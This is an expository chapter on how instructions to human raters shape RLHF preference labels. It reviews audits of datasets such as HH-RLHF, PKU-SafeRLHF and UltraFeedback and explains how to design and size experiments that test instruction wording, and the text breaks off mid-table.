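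The developers of the best-known chatbots publish less than NVIDIA did. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed three years of documentation for six families of models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. All the developers aimed at some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely specified which should come first when these conflict. OpenAI gave opposite instructions on this point for training and testing InstructGPT. Unless developers publish which aim takes priority, outsiders can't tell what a preference label means when the aims conflict.

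Chalkidis found that developers were mostly open about the form of the task, such as whether raters compared responses or edited them, but gave few details about how they selected and trained the raters. He also raises concerns that recent work often leaves out how developers collected human feedback. The survey is a working paper by one person, and it covers only what companies had published by August 2025.

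In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (2026), D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth reach a similar conclusion from a critical reading of OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017. They argue that RLHF combines two older practices. It resembles survey research because developers collect, filter and add up people's judgments, and content moderation because the result determines which outputs a system will produce or suppress.

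They find that current practice falls short of the standards of survey research in several ways, including construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure) and the definition of the population that raters are meant to represent. They also object to calling the results human preferences when developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour and then filter out disagreement. They conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to assess whether deployed systems respect a plurality of values.

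A developer could reply that it isn't surveying the public but using raters, in Coyne's terms, as a stand-in for its own judgment, so they don't need to be representative. This is a fair answer to the complaint that raters don't represent the public, but it makes the instructions more important, because the developer uses them to convey its judgment to the raters. An outsider would need to read them to know what the developer decided.

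The comparison with content moderation is harder to answer. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that developers embed value judgments so deeply in these systems that the judgments are hard to scrutinise. People usually notice when a platform deletes their post, and they can complain. But when an instruction leads raters to mark down a certain kind of answer, the trained chatbot stops giving it, and users have no way of knowing they might have received it.

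## Audits of preference datasets

Developers seldom publish everything they tell raters, but several have released the labels. An audit uses those labels to infer the standards raters applied. In the driving example, we derived a rater's choices from weights on speed and safety. An auditor starts with the choices, measures the speed and safety of every clip, and looks for the weights that best explain the choices.

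Helpfulness and harm have no natural units, so auditors of text datasets first have to label which responses have these qualities, usually with a language model. The estimated weight of each quality then depends on how the model applies a word like "harmful", as well as on how the raters interpret it.

### The room that raters have

A rater told to pick the better answer has to decide for herself what to do when helpfulness and caution conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this freedom "discretion", by analogy with the freedom judges have when the law is unclear.

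One audit used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that sought public input on how a chatbot should behave. The principles include being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. For every pair of responses, the language model GPT-4o judged which response better followed each principle, or marked that neither did.

Principles are in consensus if at least one favours one response and none favours the other, so a rater who follows them has no choice to make. They conflict if they favour different responses. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. If no principle favours either response, the rater must rely on her own judgment.

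Buyl and colleagues applied this to two datasets, the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. For these pairs, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate a priority for each principle, comparing principles instead of responses. In HH-RLHF, the highest priorities went to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom, as expected from raters judging harm.

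The researchers then compared the raters with reward models and chatbots. In the table, "against consensus" is how often a judge chose the response that the principles opposed. "Different ranking" is roughly the share of principle pairs that a judge ranked in the opposite order from the raters' main labels.

| Judge | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU | Different ranking, HH-RLHF | Different ranking, PKU |
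|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, main label | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Raters, "more helpful" | – | 20.0% | – | 25.6% |
| Raters, "safer" | – | 14.0% | – | 32.1% |
| Reward model based on Llama 3 | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model based on Mistral | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 chatbot after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral chatbot after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
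| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

Buyl and colleagues call choices against a consensus "arbitrary", which seems too harsh. The auditors picked the 21 principles afterwards, so the raters had never agreed to follow them. A single principle is also enough for a consensus. Suppose two responses are equally harmless and one is more helpful. The consensus favours the helpful one, but a rater whose job is to pick the more harmful response can only guess. If 40% of the consensus pairs were like this, she would go against the consensus in 20% of all consensus pairs through guessing alone.

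The reward models went against the consensus less often than the HH-RLHF raters whose labels they learned from. This may be because some of the raters' choices were random slips, which a model can't learn. The models also ranked the principles much as the raters did, with some exceptions. For example, the Mistral reward model gave respect for non-Western views a far lower priority than the raters had. Popular reward models that had also trained on other data differed more, by 28.4% on HH-RLHF and 36.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

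Training chatbots on these rewards did not bring their rankings closer to the raters'. On HH-RLHF, the Llama 3 chatbot's ranking differed from the raters' by 69.0% before training and 71.2% afterwards. Buyl and colleagues suggest that RLHF may fail to pass human discretion on to chatbots. However, they asked each chatbot which of two responses was better, whereas RLHF trains it to write responses, so a chatbot could write as its raters wanted and still be a poor judge. Choosing at random would go against the consensus half the time. Llama 3 did so 67.3% of the time, which suggests that it had trouble with the task itself.

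GPT-4o's near-perfect record means little, because the researchers also used GPT-4o to determine what each principle favoured. They acknowledge this problem and add that even deciding whether a response "rejects cruelty" takes discretion.

The PKU-SafeRLHF labels come closest to showing the effect of the question raters are asked, because the same pairs of responses have separate labels for which is more helpful, which is safer and which is better overall. The ranking from the "safer" labels differed from the overall one by 32.1%, about twice as much as the rankings from the two reward models trained on the overall labels. Asking people about safety therefore changed the apparent priorities more than replacing those people with a model trained on their answers. Buyl and colleagues also infer that the overall labels lean towards helpfulness, since the "more helpful" ranking differed from the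 overall one by only 25.6%. That inference is less secure, because the gap between 25.6% and 32.1% is only slightly larger than its standard error if the two estimates are independent.

### What a reward model learned from one dataset

An auditor can also examine the reward model instead of the labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier model was trained on three datasets, which covered summaries, web-based answers and following instructions. The later one was trained on the same three and HH-RLHF, which contains 160,800 pairs.

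GPT-4 Turbo tagged every conversation for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities that the dataset was meant to teach. The researchers call the other 17 "spoiler features", because a model might learn them by accident. They include eloquence and a positive tone. The researchers then estimated how much each feature added to a conversation's reward:

$$R(t) = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k f_k(t) + \varepsilon$$

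Here f is 1 if conversation t has feature k and 0 otherwise, and β is the number of points the feature adds. The term α accounts for whatever the two conversations in a pair share, such as the prompt, and ε is the remaining error.

Harmlessness lowered the reward by 0.85 points in the earlier model and raised it by 2.09 in the later one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a harmless response had a 30% chance of beating an otherwise similar harmful one in the earlier model and an 89% chance in the later one. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. The later model also rewarded refusals more strongly.

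Comparing models before and after training gives better evidence that HH-RLHF caused these changes. However, the dataset combines labels collected under Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness instructions, and Revel and colleagues fitted one set of β values to all of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues had found that reward models trained only on the helpfulness labels treated harmful responses very differently from those trained only on the harmlessness labels. The 2.09-point figure therefore reflects a mix of the two standards and probably doesn't describe either accurately.

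The later reward model agreed with the human labels on 74% of pairs, up from 57%. It scored the rejected response higher in the other 26%, including 8% that the earlier model had got right. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", but the model may not always be wrong. They used GPT-4 Turbo's tags to infer which response GPT-4 Turbo would favour in each pair. Where the tags differed, they supported the raters' choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong.

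Some of the disputed labels may be mistakes, and others may come from the raters' instructions. Anthropic told its helpfulness raters never to reward false statements, so a rater could reject a thorough answer that contained an invented fact, and a model judging only helpfulness might classify that choice as an error. For 73% of pairs, the tags for helpfulness and harmlessness didn't favour either response. Much of the dataset therefore consists of close calls, where a small influence could decide the label.

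Style can still affect the reward. The researchers had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone and checked that the meaning stayed similar. Among pairs that kept the same helpfulness and harmlessness tags, the reward model's agreement with the raters fell to 71%. The odds of a new error were 13% higher when the rewriting had made the preferred response less positive.

### A safety scorer and the UltraFeedback labels

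UltraFeedback is a public dataset widely used to train open chatbots, such as Zephyr-7B and Tülu 3. Its answers have separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. A popular version reduces these ratings to one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt.

The four ratings cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, but not safety. Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous. An answer that complies might get 5 on all four, while an honest refusal might get 5 for honesty and truthfulness but 1 for the other two. If the dataset's makers averaged the ratings, the dangerous answer would score 5 and the refusal 3, even though nobody had decided that helpfulness should outweigh safety.

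The authors of a 2026 audit, *Helpful or Safe?*, had three automatic scorers judge 500 random pairs from the dataset.

| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, general quality | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, general quality | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety score only | 45.2% |

ArmoRM's overall score mostly reproduced the labels, but its safety score, which was trained on a separate safety dataset, matched them slightly less often than chance (p = 0.033). The labels therefore reflect a particular standard that has little to do with safety.

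The safety scorer's 45.2% agreement with UltraFeedback's labels doesn't show that the dataset favours unsafe answers. A strong preference for unsafe answers would have made agreement much lower, and with 500 pairs the true figure could be almost 50%. For many ordinary questions, the answers probably differ little in safety, so the scorer's choice may be close to random. An audit of only the risky prompts would better test how the labels trade helpfulness against safety.

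UltraFeedback's ratings also came from an AI, so the audit shows how much a rating standard matters, but not how people respond to the wording of instructions.

### Whether the labels record preferences

The audits so far treat each label as evidence of what a rater prefers. Ghafouri and colleagues question this and sort ratings into four types. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases where someone scored an identical response to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart.

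| Type of response | Example | One person's scores | Share of the 44 cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no real preference) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference (formed while answering) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact (confusion or inattention) | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen raters |
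| Genuine preference, still unsettled | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | 2% | Use for training |

The 2% figure comes only from ratings that conflicted, so it doesn't show that genuine preferences are rare. A person with a firm view would usually give similar scores each time. The researchers also sorted the cases by their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so it is unsurprising that they classed every greeting as a non-attitude.

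Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. A developer can ask about the same item again later, reword the item, reverse the order of two responses, or compare answers to different items that involve the same value.

The measured rate of inconsistency depends heavily on which ratings the researchers compare. In their main table, scores differ by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of very similar PRISM items, or 20%. In an appendix that applies the same similarity cutoff to 43,933 pairs, the share is 55%.

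The rewording test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

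The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7 across all raters. For the other two pairs, the averages differed by about a point or less, so individual differences largely cancelled out. The reactor prompts may not be fully equivalent, since the second also includes a reference to maximising power output, which could sound like ordinary engineering.

This comparison changed the prompts raters judged but kept the question the same, so it didn't test how instructions affect them. The researchers came closer in a survey of 15 people, where one example asked either "How much do you like this answer?" or "How much do you prefer this response?" They report framing results only for two pairs of reworded harm prompts, so the survey doesn't show whether changing "like" to "prefer" mattered.

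### What filtering inconsistent raters removes

Ghafouri and colleagues write that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points. One might assume that these raters contradicted themselves about the same prompt. In fact, the researchers measured how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

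$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random groups of her ratings}}$$

Each random group contains as many ratings as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

A careful rater can easily have a high ratio. Suppose Ana gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 30. Her ratings never vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0. Ben rates each prompt by what the user wants. In both themes, half the prompts ask for help to hurt someone, and he gives those 90. The other half ask how to prevent harm, and he gives those 30. His average and overall spread are the same as Ana's, but his ratio is about 1. Filtering would remove Ben and keep Ana, even if he would give the same ratings next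 week.

In PluriHarms, people with high ratios also tended to rate prompts as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues describe these judgments as permissive and unstable. Alternatively, some people may treat any mention of a dangerous subject as harmful, and so give high harm ratings with little variation, while others distinguish between requests. We can't tell from the ratio which explanation is right.

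The 13-point figure also needs correcting, because 13.19 points is the gap between the average ratings of people below and above the median ratio. If the two groups are the same size, the overall average lies halfway between the two group averages, so removing the less consistent half raises it by about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure is harder to check. In an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6% or report how many verdicts would flip if the researchers split the raters at random, although some close verdicts surely would.

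Whatever the exact numbers, filtering by this ratio would make the PluriHarms labels stricter. A developer could therefore get a more cautious reward model by choosing whose answers to keep, without changing the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting raters improves reward models. Asking raters about the same prompts again would be a fairer way to identify unstable answers, and would probably keep Ben.

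### Why labels cannot reveal the instruction

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues use preference data to learn readable descriptions of what raters prefer. They report that different datasets can reward opposite features, especially on safety. The raters may have had opposite instructions, but this finding alone does not show that they did.

Raters' preferences about refusals can depend on the requests as well as the instructions. The reward model that Revel and colleagues studied learned to reward refusals, while raters in Hosking and colleagues' study penalised them more than any other fault. The instructions differed between the two datasets, but so did the requests. Many of Anthropic's crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful responses, which a chatbot often should refuse. Hosking and colleagues used requests for summaries and product descriptions,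 among other things, where a refusal is usually a failure. The same people, following the same instruction, could have rewarded refusals in one dataset and penalised them in the other.

Differences between the models that wrote the responses can also mislead an auditor. Suppose one model writes long, safe answers and another writes short, risky ones. Raters told to choose the safer answer would pick the long ones, and so would raters told to choose the more thorough answer. The labels would be identical, so an auditor could not tell from them which instruction the raters had.

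Different raters may also respond differently to the same words, as people in different countries did when a survey question mentioned freedom. An auditor who compares two datasets usually faces all these differences at once. Examining a single dataset avoids them, but if everyone in it answered the same question, the labels show only the combined effect of what raters valued and what the question emphasised.

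The separate labels in PKU-SafeRLHF avoid part of the problem, but raters answered two different questions, "more helpful" and "safer", each with its own guidelines. They had to judge helpfulness only by quality, clarity and relevance, and to rank any response free of 19 kinds of harm as safer than one that contained any of them. Comparing the two sets of labels therefore shows the effect of asking a different question, which is a much larger change than adding a sentence about safety to a question about overall quality.

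## Judging and testing an instruction

In the worked example, reminding raters that safety comes first lowered the share who chose the fast, close pass from 73% to 27%. Whether that change is an error depends on which of Coyne's three roles the developer wanted the raters to fill. They could extend the developer's own judgment, supply evidence about something, or have authority over the system as representatives of the public.

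### When a wording effect is an error

If raters extend the developer's judgment, the right answer is the one the developer would have given. A developer whose policy puts safety first would have picked the patient pass, so the neutral question produced wrong labels and the reminder corrects them. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences and used 75% agreement with them as a rough cutoff when selecting raters. Such a developer can check an instruction by having its own staff label some of the pairs. The reminder might still push raters too far toward caution. If the staff would choose the patient pass over the fast one, but not the parked car over the patient pass, some of the labels collected with the reminder are wrong.

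Now suppose that raters' labels are evidence about which pass is less likely to end in a collision. The reminder doesn't change the risk to the cyclist, so if the majority switches from one pass to the other, one of the two majorities is mistaken. The reminder may have made people look harder at the gap between car and cyclist, or it may have made them assume that slow driving is safe driving. We can't tell from the labels which majority is right, but we might be able to tell from crash data or a good simulator.

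Raters can also supply evidence about what other people want. If the developer wants to know which pass passengers prefer, the reminder distorts the raters' answers, because passengers won't have read it before they get into the car.

If raters have authority, an instruction that safety comes first causes a different kind of distortion. Their job is to decide how long a passenger should wait for the sake of a cyclist, and the instruction takes that decision away from them. As an example of a suitable question, Coyne suggests asking a representative of the community how she would weigh helpfulness against harmfulness. The developer could still tell her how often cars hit cyclists, provided the information is accurate and not selected to produce a particular answer.

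Few rating projects could claim this kind of authority. Coyne argues that the raters would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and that the developer would have to accept their decisions. A company that hires people for agreeing with it, and overrules them when they don't, is using them to apply its own judgment. If it then announces that the public prefers cautious cars, it is presenting its own priority as the public's. Coyne calls this misattribution and worries that it makes responsibility for harm seem to pass from the developer to the raters.

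Many instructions leave the rater's task unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne thinks a rater could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own opinion. If raters choose different standards, the dataset mixes three kinds of judgment. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree, but he has not tested it, and he calls for experiments on instructions and interviews with raters.

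He advises choosing a job for each quality separately. The developer can decide the chatbot's tone, while a medication dose calls for evidence about facts and offensive language calls for evidence about community standards. People with authority should decide whether a chatbot takes sides in a political controversy. Safety does not fit neatly under any one of these because it involves both a fact, the chance of a crash, and a judgment about how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one. The instruction "Remember that safety comes first" can change raters' answers to both at once.

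### Questions that people answer well

When the labels are evidence, a developer can look for the wording that produces the most accurate answers. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that different ways of asking will interact differently with people's biases. They suggested that "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" may get more accurate answers than "Do you prefer A or B?", because it brings in reasoning that a quick judgment leaves out. Asking about frequencies may also help. Instead of asking whether a pass is risky, a developer could ask how many of 100 such passes would end with the cyclist on the ground.

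Adding raters cannot make up for a bad question. If 60% of people answer a factual question correctly and they answer independently, the majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time. If a worse wording lowers the share to 40%, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Irving and Askell point out that in group decisions generally, a majority vote strengthens judgments that are slightly better than chance and makes slightly worse ones much worse.

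To find out which wording works better, the developer needs some cases with known answers. Irving and Askell recommend starting with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judges can't. For driving, a developer could show recordings that stop just before the car reaches the cyclist and ask which pass ended badly. A wording that does well on these clips might do worse on clips without known answers, but Irving and Askell think the ranking of two methods may carry over to new cases more reliably than a measured level of accuracy. They also recommend setting aside questions that people can't answer reliably and training the system to recognise that it doesn't know the answers.

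None of this helps when a question has no correct answer. Someone who says she would accept a two-minute delay but not a ten-minute one is no more or less accurate than someone who would accept both. An argument added to such a question could inform her or pressure her, and accuracy scores can't show which it did.

### Steering raters towards an algorithm's assumptions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend choosing questions that make people answer in the way the learning algorithm assumes. They claim this changes how people apply their values when comparing clips but doesn't change the values themselves. They add that even a model that perfectly describes how people compare clips might not be the best one to use, because another might need fewer labels, have better mathematical guarantees or be easier to compute. It could then make sense to get people to answer more as that other model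 assumes.

A developer who tells raters how to judge may settle the result in advance, depending on what the instruction leaves open. Suppose raters in the delivery game learn to judge each clip by the points collected in it. One three-move path stays on plain road and loses 3 points. Another picks up a coin but crosses two brick squares, so it loses 5 points and gains whatever a coin is worth. A rater who values the coin at 1 point will usually choose the plain road, and a rater who values it at 5 will usually choose the coin. Both follow the instruction, and their labels still reflect how they value coins.

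Under a strict rule that the safer clip always wins, a rater who would wait ten minutes to avoid frightening a cyclist would give the same labels as one who wouldn't wait ten seconds.

Steering raters towards an assumption is therefore easier to defend than steering them towards a priority, though the two can overlap. For example, a developer who has raters judge outcomes instead of decisions because the maths is easier has also chosen to reward lucky gambles. The claim that people's values stay the same is also hard to check outside a game with known points.

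Irving and Askell defend intervening in general. They argue that most social scientists avoid influencing people because they want to know how people behave in ordinary life, whereas developers want the best judgments they can get. Developers can therefore train raters and drop those who judge badly, as long as the selection doesn't introduce too much bias. This argument works when "best" has a meaning independent of the raters, as it does for collisions. When raters have authority over the system, dropping them for judging badly would be like a government removing jurors until it got the verdict it wanted.

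A developer may not have to choose a single way of judging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several datasets by asking raters different questions, so that an algorithm can combine information about outcomes with information about decisions.

### Fixing the target and checking the words

To test an instruction, a developer first writes down the target, before anyone sees a label. The target could be "the choice our safety team would make after watching both clips twice" or "the choice of a representative sample of cyclists and passengers", but "safe driving" is too vague. Without a target, the developer can measure how much the labels differ between two wordings but has no grounds for preferring either wording.

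The next step is to write a neutral version of the question, a version with the planned emphasis, and at least one more that expresses the same emphasis in other words. If "safety comes first" and "avoiding harm is the top priority" produce different labels, the exact phrase matters as well as the idea.

A few raters should then work through some pairs under each version and explain what they think the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this kind of check to find misreadings that consistency tests miss. They also suggest looking for items that groups of raters answer differently for reasons unrelated to the quality under study. For example, "safe" might mean legal to one group and gentle to another.

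Misreading a question can lead a judge to the wrong answer. Irving and Askell describe an early, informal trial of an AI safety method called debate. Two experts argued over whether two classes of problem in computer science are probably equal, and a layperson decided who was telling the truth. The layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a later debate on another question, judges could interrupt to ask what things meant, and all of them identified the honest expert. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but asking the first judge what she thought the question meant would have quickly revealed the misunderstanding.

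Interviews can show how raters understand a question, but they are a poor guide to what the labels will reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people in the PRISM dataset said they cared about with how they judged chatbot responses. Their stated priorities matched the qualities they perceived in the responses, but on average had almost no relation to the measurable text features the researchers chose to represent those priorities. The exception was length, where people's requests did match the weight they gave it. A rater may sincerely say she put safety first and see the responses she chose as safer, while a reward model trained on her labels learns nothing the developer would recognise as safety.

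For the main test, the developer randomly assigns each rater to one version of the question and shows every group the same pairs. Most of the pairs should involve a trade-off between speed and safety, so that a change of emphasis can matter. The order of the two clips should also be random, in case hurried raters tend to click on the left. Raters should take any comprehension test before they see the question under study, so that the wording can't affect who gets excluded. Developers should also write down in advance the main measure they will compare, such as the share of pairs in which raters choose the clip with the wider gap. Otherwise, with several wordings and several measures, one of them will probably show an effect by chance.

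### How many raters a test needs

Suppose that the neutral question splits raters evenly and the developer wants to detect a wording that moves the share choosing the safer clip from 50% to 55%. Two conventions set the size of the test. If the wording has no effect, the test should wrongly report one only 5% of the time. If the five-point shift is real, the test should detect it 80% of the time. The number of independent judgments needed for each wording is then

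$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\big[\,0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45\,\big]}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the shift, detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many judgments.

Because one person's answers resemble each other, the real requirement is higher. If each rater judges m pairs and the correlation between two of her judgments is ρ, the developer has to multiply the total by

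$$1 + (m - 1)\,\rho$$

With 50 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. The test then needs about 5,400 judgments for each wording, or 108 raters.

| Pairs per rater | Raters per wording | Judgments per wording |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 227 | 2,270 |
| 50 | 108 | 5,400 |
| 200 | 86 | 17,200 |

Having each rater judge 200 pairs instead of 50 reduces the number of raters needed by only 22. With a correlation of 0.05, the test needs at least 78 raters however many pairs each one judges, so a developer with a fixed budget should usually hire more people and ask each of them to judge fewer pairs. The correlation is a guess until a pilot study measures it. If each rater judges 50 pairs, the test would need 62 raters at a correlation of 0.02 and 185 at 0.10.

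The driving-game experiment on question wording had nine people per group. By the same arithmetic, it could reliably detect only shifts of about 17 points or more, so a null result from groups that size is almost no evidence about whether a five-point effect exists.

The formula makes some simplifications. Showing every group the same pairs removes some of the variation between groups, so the true requirement may be a little lower. A wording may also affect some pairs strongly and others not at all, and a test with few pairs could happen to contain mostly one kind. With 5,400 judgments per wording, ten raters could judge each of 540 pairs. A developer who compares three new wordings with the neutral one also needs about a third more judgments, because each comparison needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

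### How often people change their own answers

People sometimes change their answer to exactly the same question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often this happens in a study of personalised chatbots. Participants compared two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one response drew on a profile of the participant. Under the instructions, participants chose which response they would rather receive overall, and nothing in the wording implied that a more personal response was better.

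Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 51 cases, or 68.0%. When they had first called a response "much better", they favoured it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance, and the overall 68.0% could easily be ten points higher or lower. Some of the changes were probably not full reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same".

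A developer who ignored this could badly misread a test. If the same people answered the neutral question on Monday and the safety-first question on Thursday, and 32% of their choices changed, the wording might not be the cause, because ten people in this study changed as many of their choices when the wording stayed the same. To measure how often choices change without a change of wording in its own task, a developer has to repeat some pairs under the same wording, a few days apart. Switching people from one wording to another is also risky because habits from the first can persist, as they did after people had trained an AI in the ultimatum game.

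When separate groups answer each question, random changes in raters' answers don't look like a wording effect, because they go in both directions, but they do make a real effect look smaller. If we ignore ties, a rater who picks her usual favourite 80% of the time will agree with herself in 68% of repeats (0.8² + 0.2²). Suppose a new wording changes her favourite from the fast clip to the safe one in 10% of pairs. In those pairs, her chance of choosing the safe clip rises from 20% to 80%, so the developer sees the overall share of safe choices rise by 6 percentage points rather than 10.

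The researchers dealt with the noise by testing their reward model only on pairs in which people had called one response "much better". This gives cleaner labels, but it would be a poor choice for a test of wording, because a change of emphasis is most likely to matter in close calls. The wording could also affect how often people say "much better".

### From labels to policies

The developer also needs to test how the instructions affect the trained policy, because a small shift in the labels can change the best available behaviour and a large one may not. To do this, the developer trains one reward model on each group's labels and one policy on each reward model. The pairs, the number of labels, the training settings and the starting policy should stay the same.

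Two policies will differ somewhat even if the wording had no effect, because different people supplied the labels and training involves chance. One way to measure this baseline difference is to split the raters who saw the neutral question into two random halves and train a policy on each. If the two neutral policies pass cyclists at distances that differ by 20 centimetres, a 15-centimetre difference between the neutral and safety-first policies is no evidence of a wording effect. All of a rater's answers should go in the same half, because dividing them would make the halves more alike than two separate groups of raters would be.

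The developer then has to choose how to judge the policies. A reward model trained on answers to one wording would favour the policy trained with it. Measurements of behaviour, such as collisions, passing distances, journey times and needless stops, are better where they exist. For everything else, new raters can compare the policies using the written target, and some can also answer each of the original questions. If raters prefer the safety-first policy only when asked the safety-first question, the policy has learned to satisfy that wording rather than the written target.

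Automatic judges are cheaper but may not agree with the people they replace. In the study of personalised responses, a language model with access to the user's profile predicted the user's clear preferences 59.6% of the time, and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%. According to *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, this was close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. Both kinds of judge chose the personalised response much more often than users did. A developer who used such a judge to compare two instructions might simply pick the one that better matches the judge's choices, rather than users' preferences.

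### Emphasising safety or asking about it separately

A test can also compare an instruction that emphasizes safety with Safe RLHF, in which raters judge safety separately and the developer combines the answers. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, using a racing game where the car must cover as much track as possible without driving onto the grass.

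Their method begins with a simulator learned from recordings of earlier drives. A person drives in the simulator for a few minutes, deliberately making some mistakes, and the researchers cut the drives into short clips. For each pair of clips, the rater says whether each one is safe. If only one is safe, it wins, and if neither is, they tie. The rater says which one she prefers only if both are safe.

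The reason for a choice affects its label. In ordinary preference learning, the label is 1 whenever the rater prefers the first clip. Here it is 1 if she prefers the first clip because the second is unsafe, but only 0.75 if both are safe and she likes the first one better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss for a pair is lowest when the predicted probability that the first clip wins equals the label. A label of 0.75 therefore trains the reward model to score the first clip about 1.1 points higher, while a label of 1 trains it to make the gap as large as possible, so safety reasons affect the reward model more strongly than any other reason.

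For games with several dangers, the researchers rank the reasons by severity and let the worst one set the label. If k is the most severe reason that applies to a pair and w is its weight, the label is

$$\mu = \begin{cases} w_k & \text{if the rater prefers the first clip} \\ 0.5 & \text{if she rates them equal} \\ 1 - w_k & \text{if she prefers the second clip} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the car hits a pothole and another car in one clip and avoids both in the other. Only the collision counts, so the weight on collisions determines the label.

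With 500 pairs, the car trained this way spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on ordinary preferences. It slowed down for bends where the others sometimes slid off. It also covered less track than the others, and significantly less than the better of the two ordinary versions. Labeling took only slightly longer with the extra questions, at 7.9 seconds per pair compared with 7.1 to 7.4. But each result comes from ten test drives by one trained car, using labels from one main rater, so the significance tests provide little evidence about what other raters' labels would produce.

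The comparison is closer to a test of emphasis than it first appears. Even in the ordinary versions, the instruction put safety first, so a car that stayed on the road beat one that touched the grass. The new method also recorded why each clip won and gave a lower weight to every reason other than safety. When the researchers raised that weight from 0.75 to 1, the method became effectively the same as the ordinary version with ties. The improvement therefore came from the weights, which asking about safety separately made possible.

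Separate questions also showed where people disagreed. A second rater judged the same 600 pairs. Among pairs that both answered, the two disagreed on about 2% of those with an unsafe clip and about 23% of those in which both clips were safe. The 2% understates their disagreement because either rater could skip a doubtful pair, and skipped pairs don't count. The second rater also tended to call driving at the edge of the road safe, and the car trained on those labels went near the edge slightly more often, so safety still needs to be defined even when it has its own question.

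The method is much more sensitive to mistakes about safety than to mistakes about ordinary preferences. The researchers randomly changed the answers for 60% of the pairs in which both clips were safe, and the car still kept off the grass. When they corrupted answers for pairs with an unsafe clip, the car stopped driving safely once more than about 15% of those answers were wrong. A developer using such labels should therefore spend most of its checking on the safety answers.

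In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, small changes to the weights redirected the car. The table compares three settings with one in which every weight was 1.

| Weight on grass | Weight on potholes | Weight on cars | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
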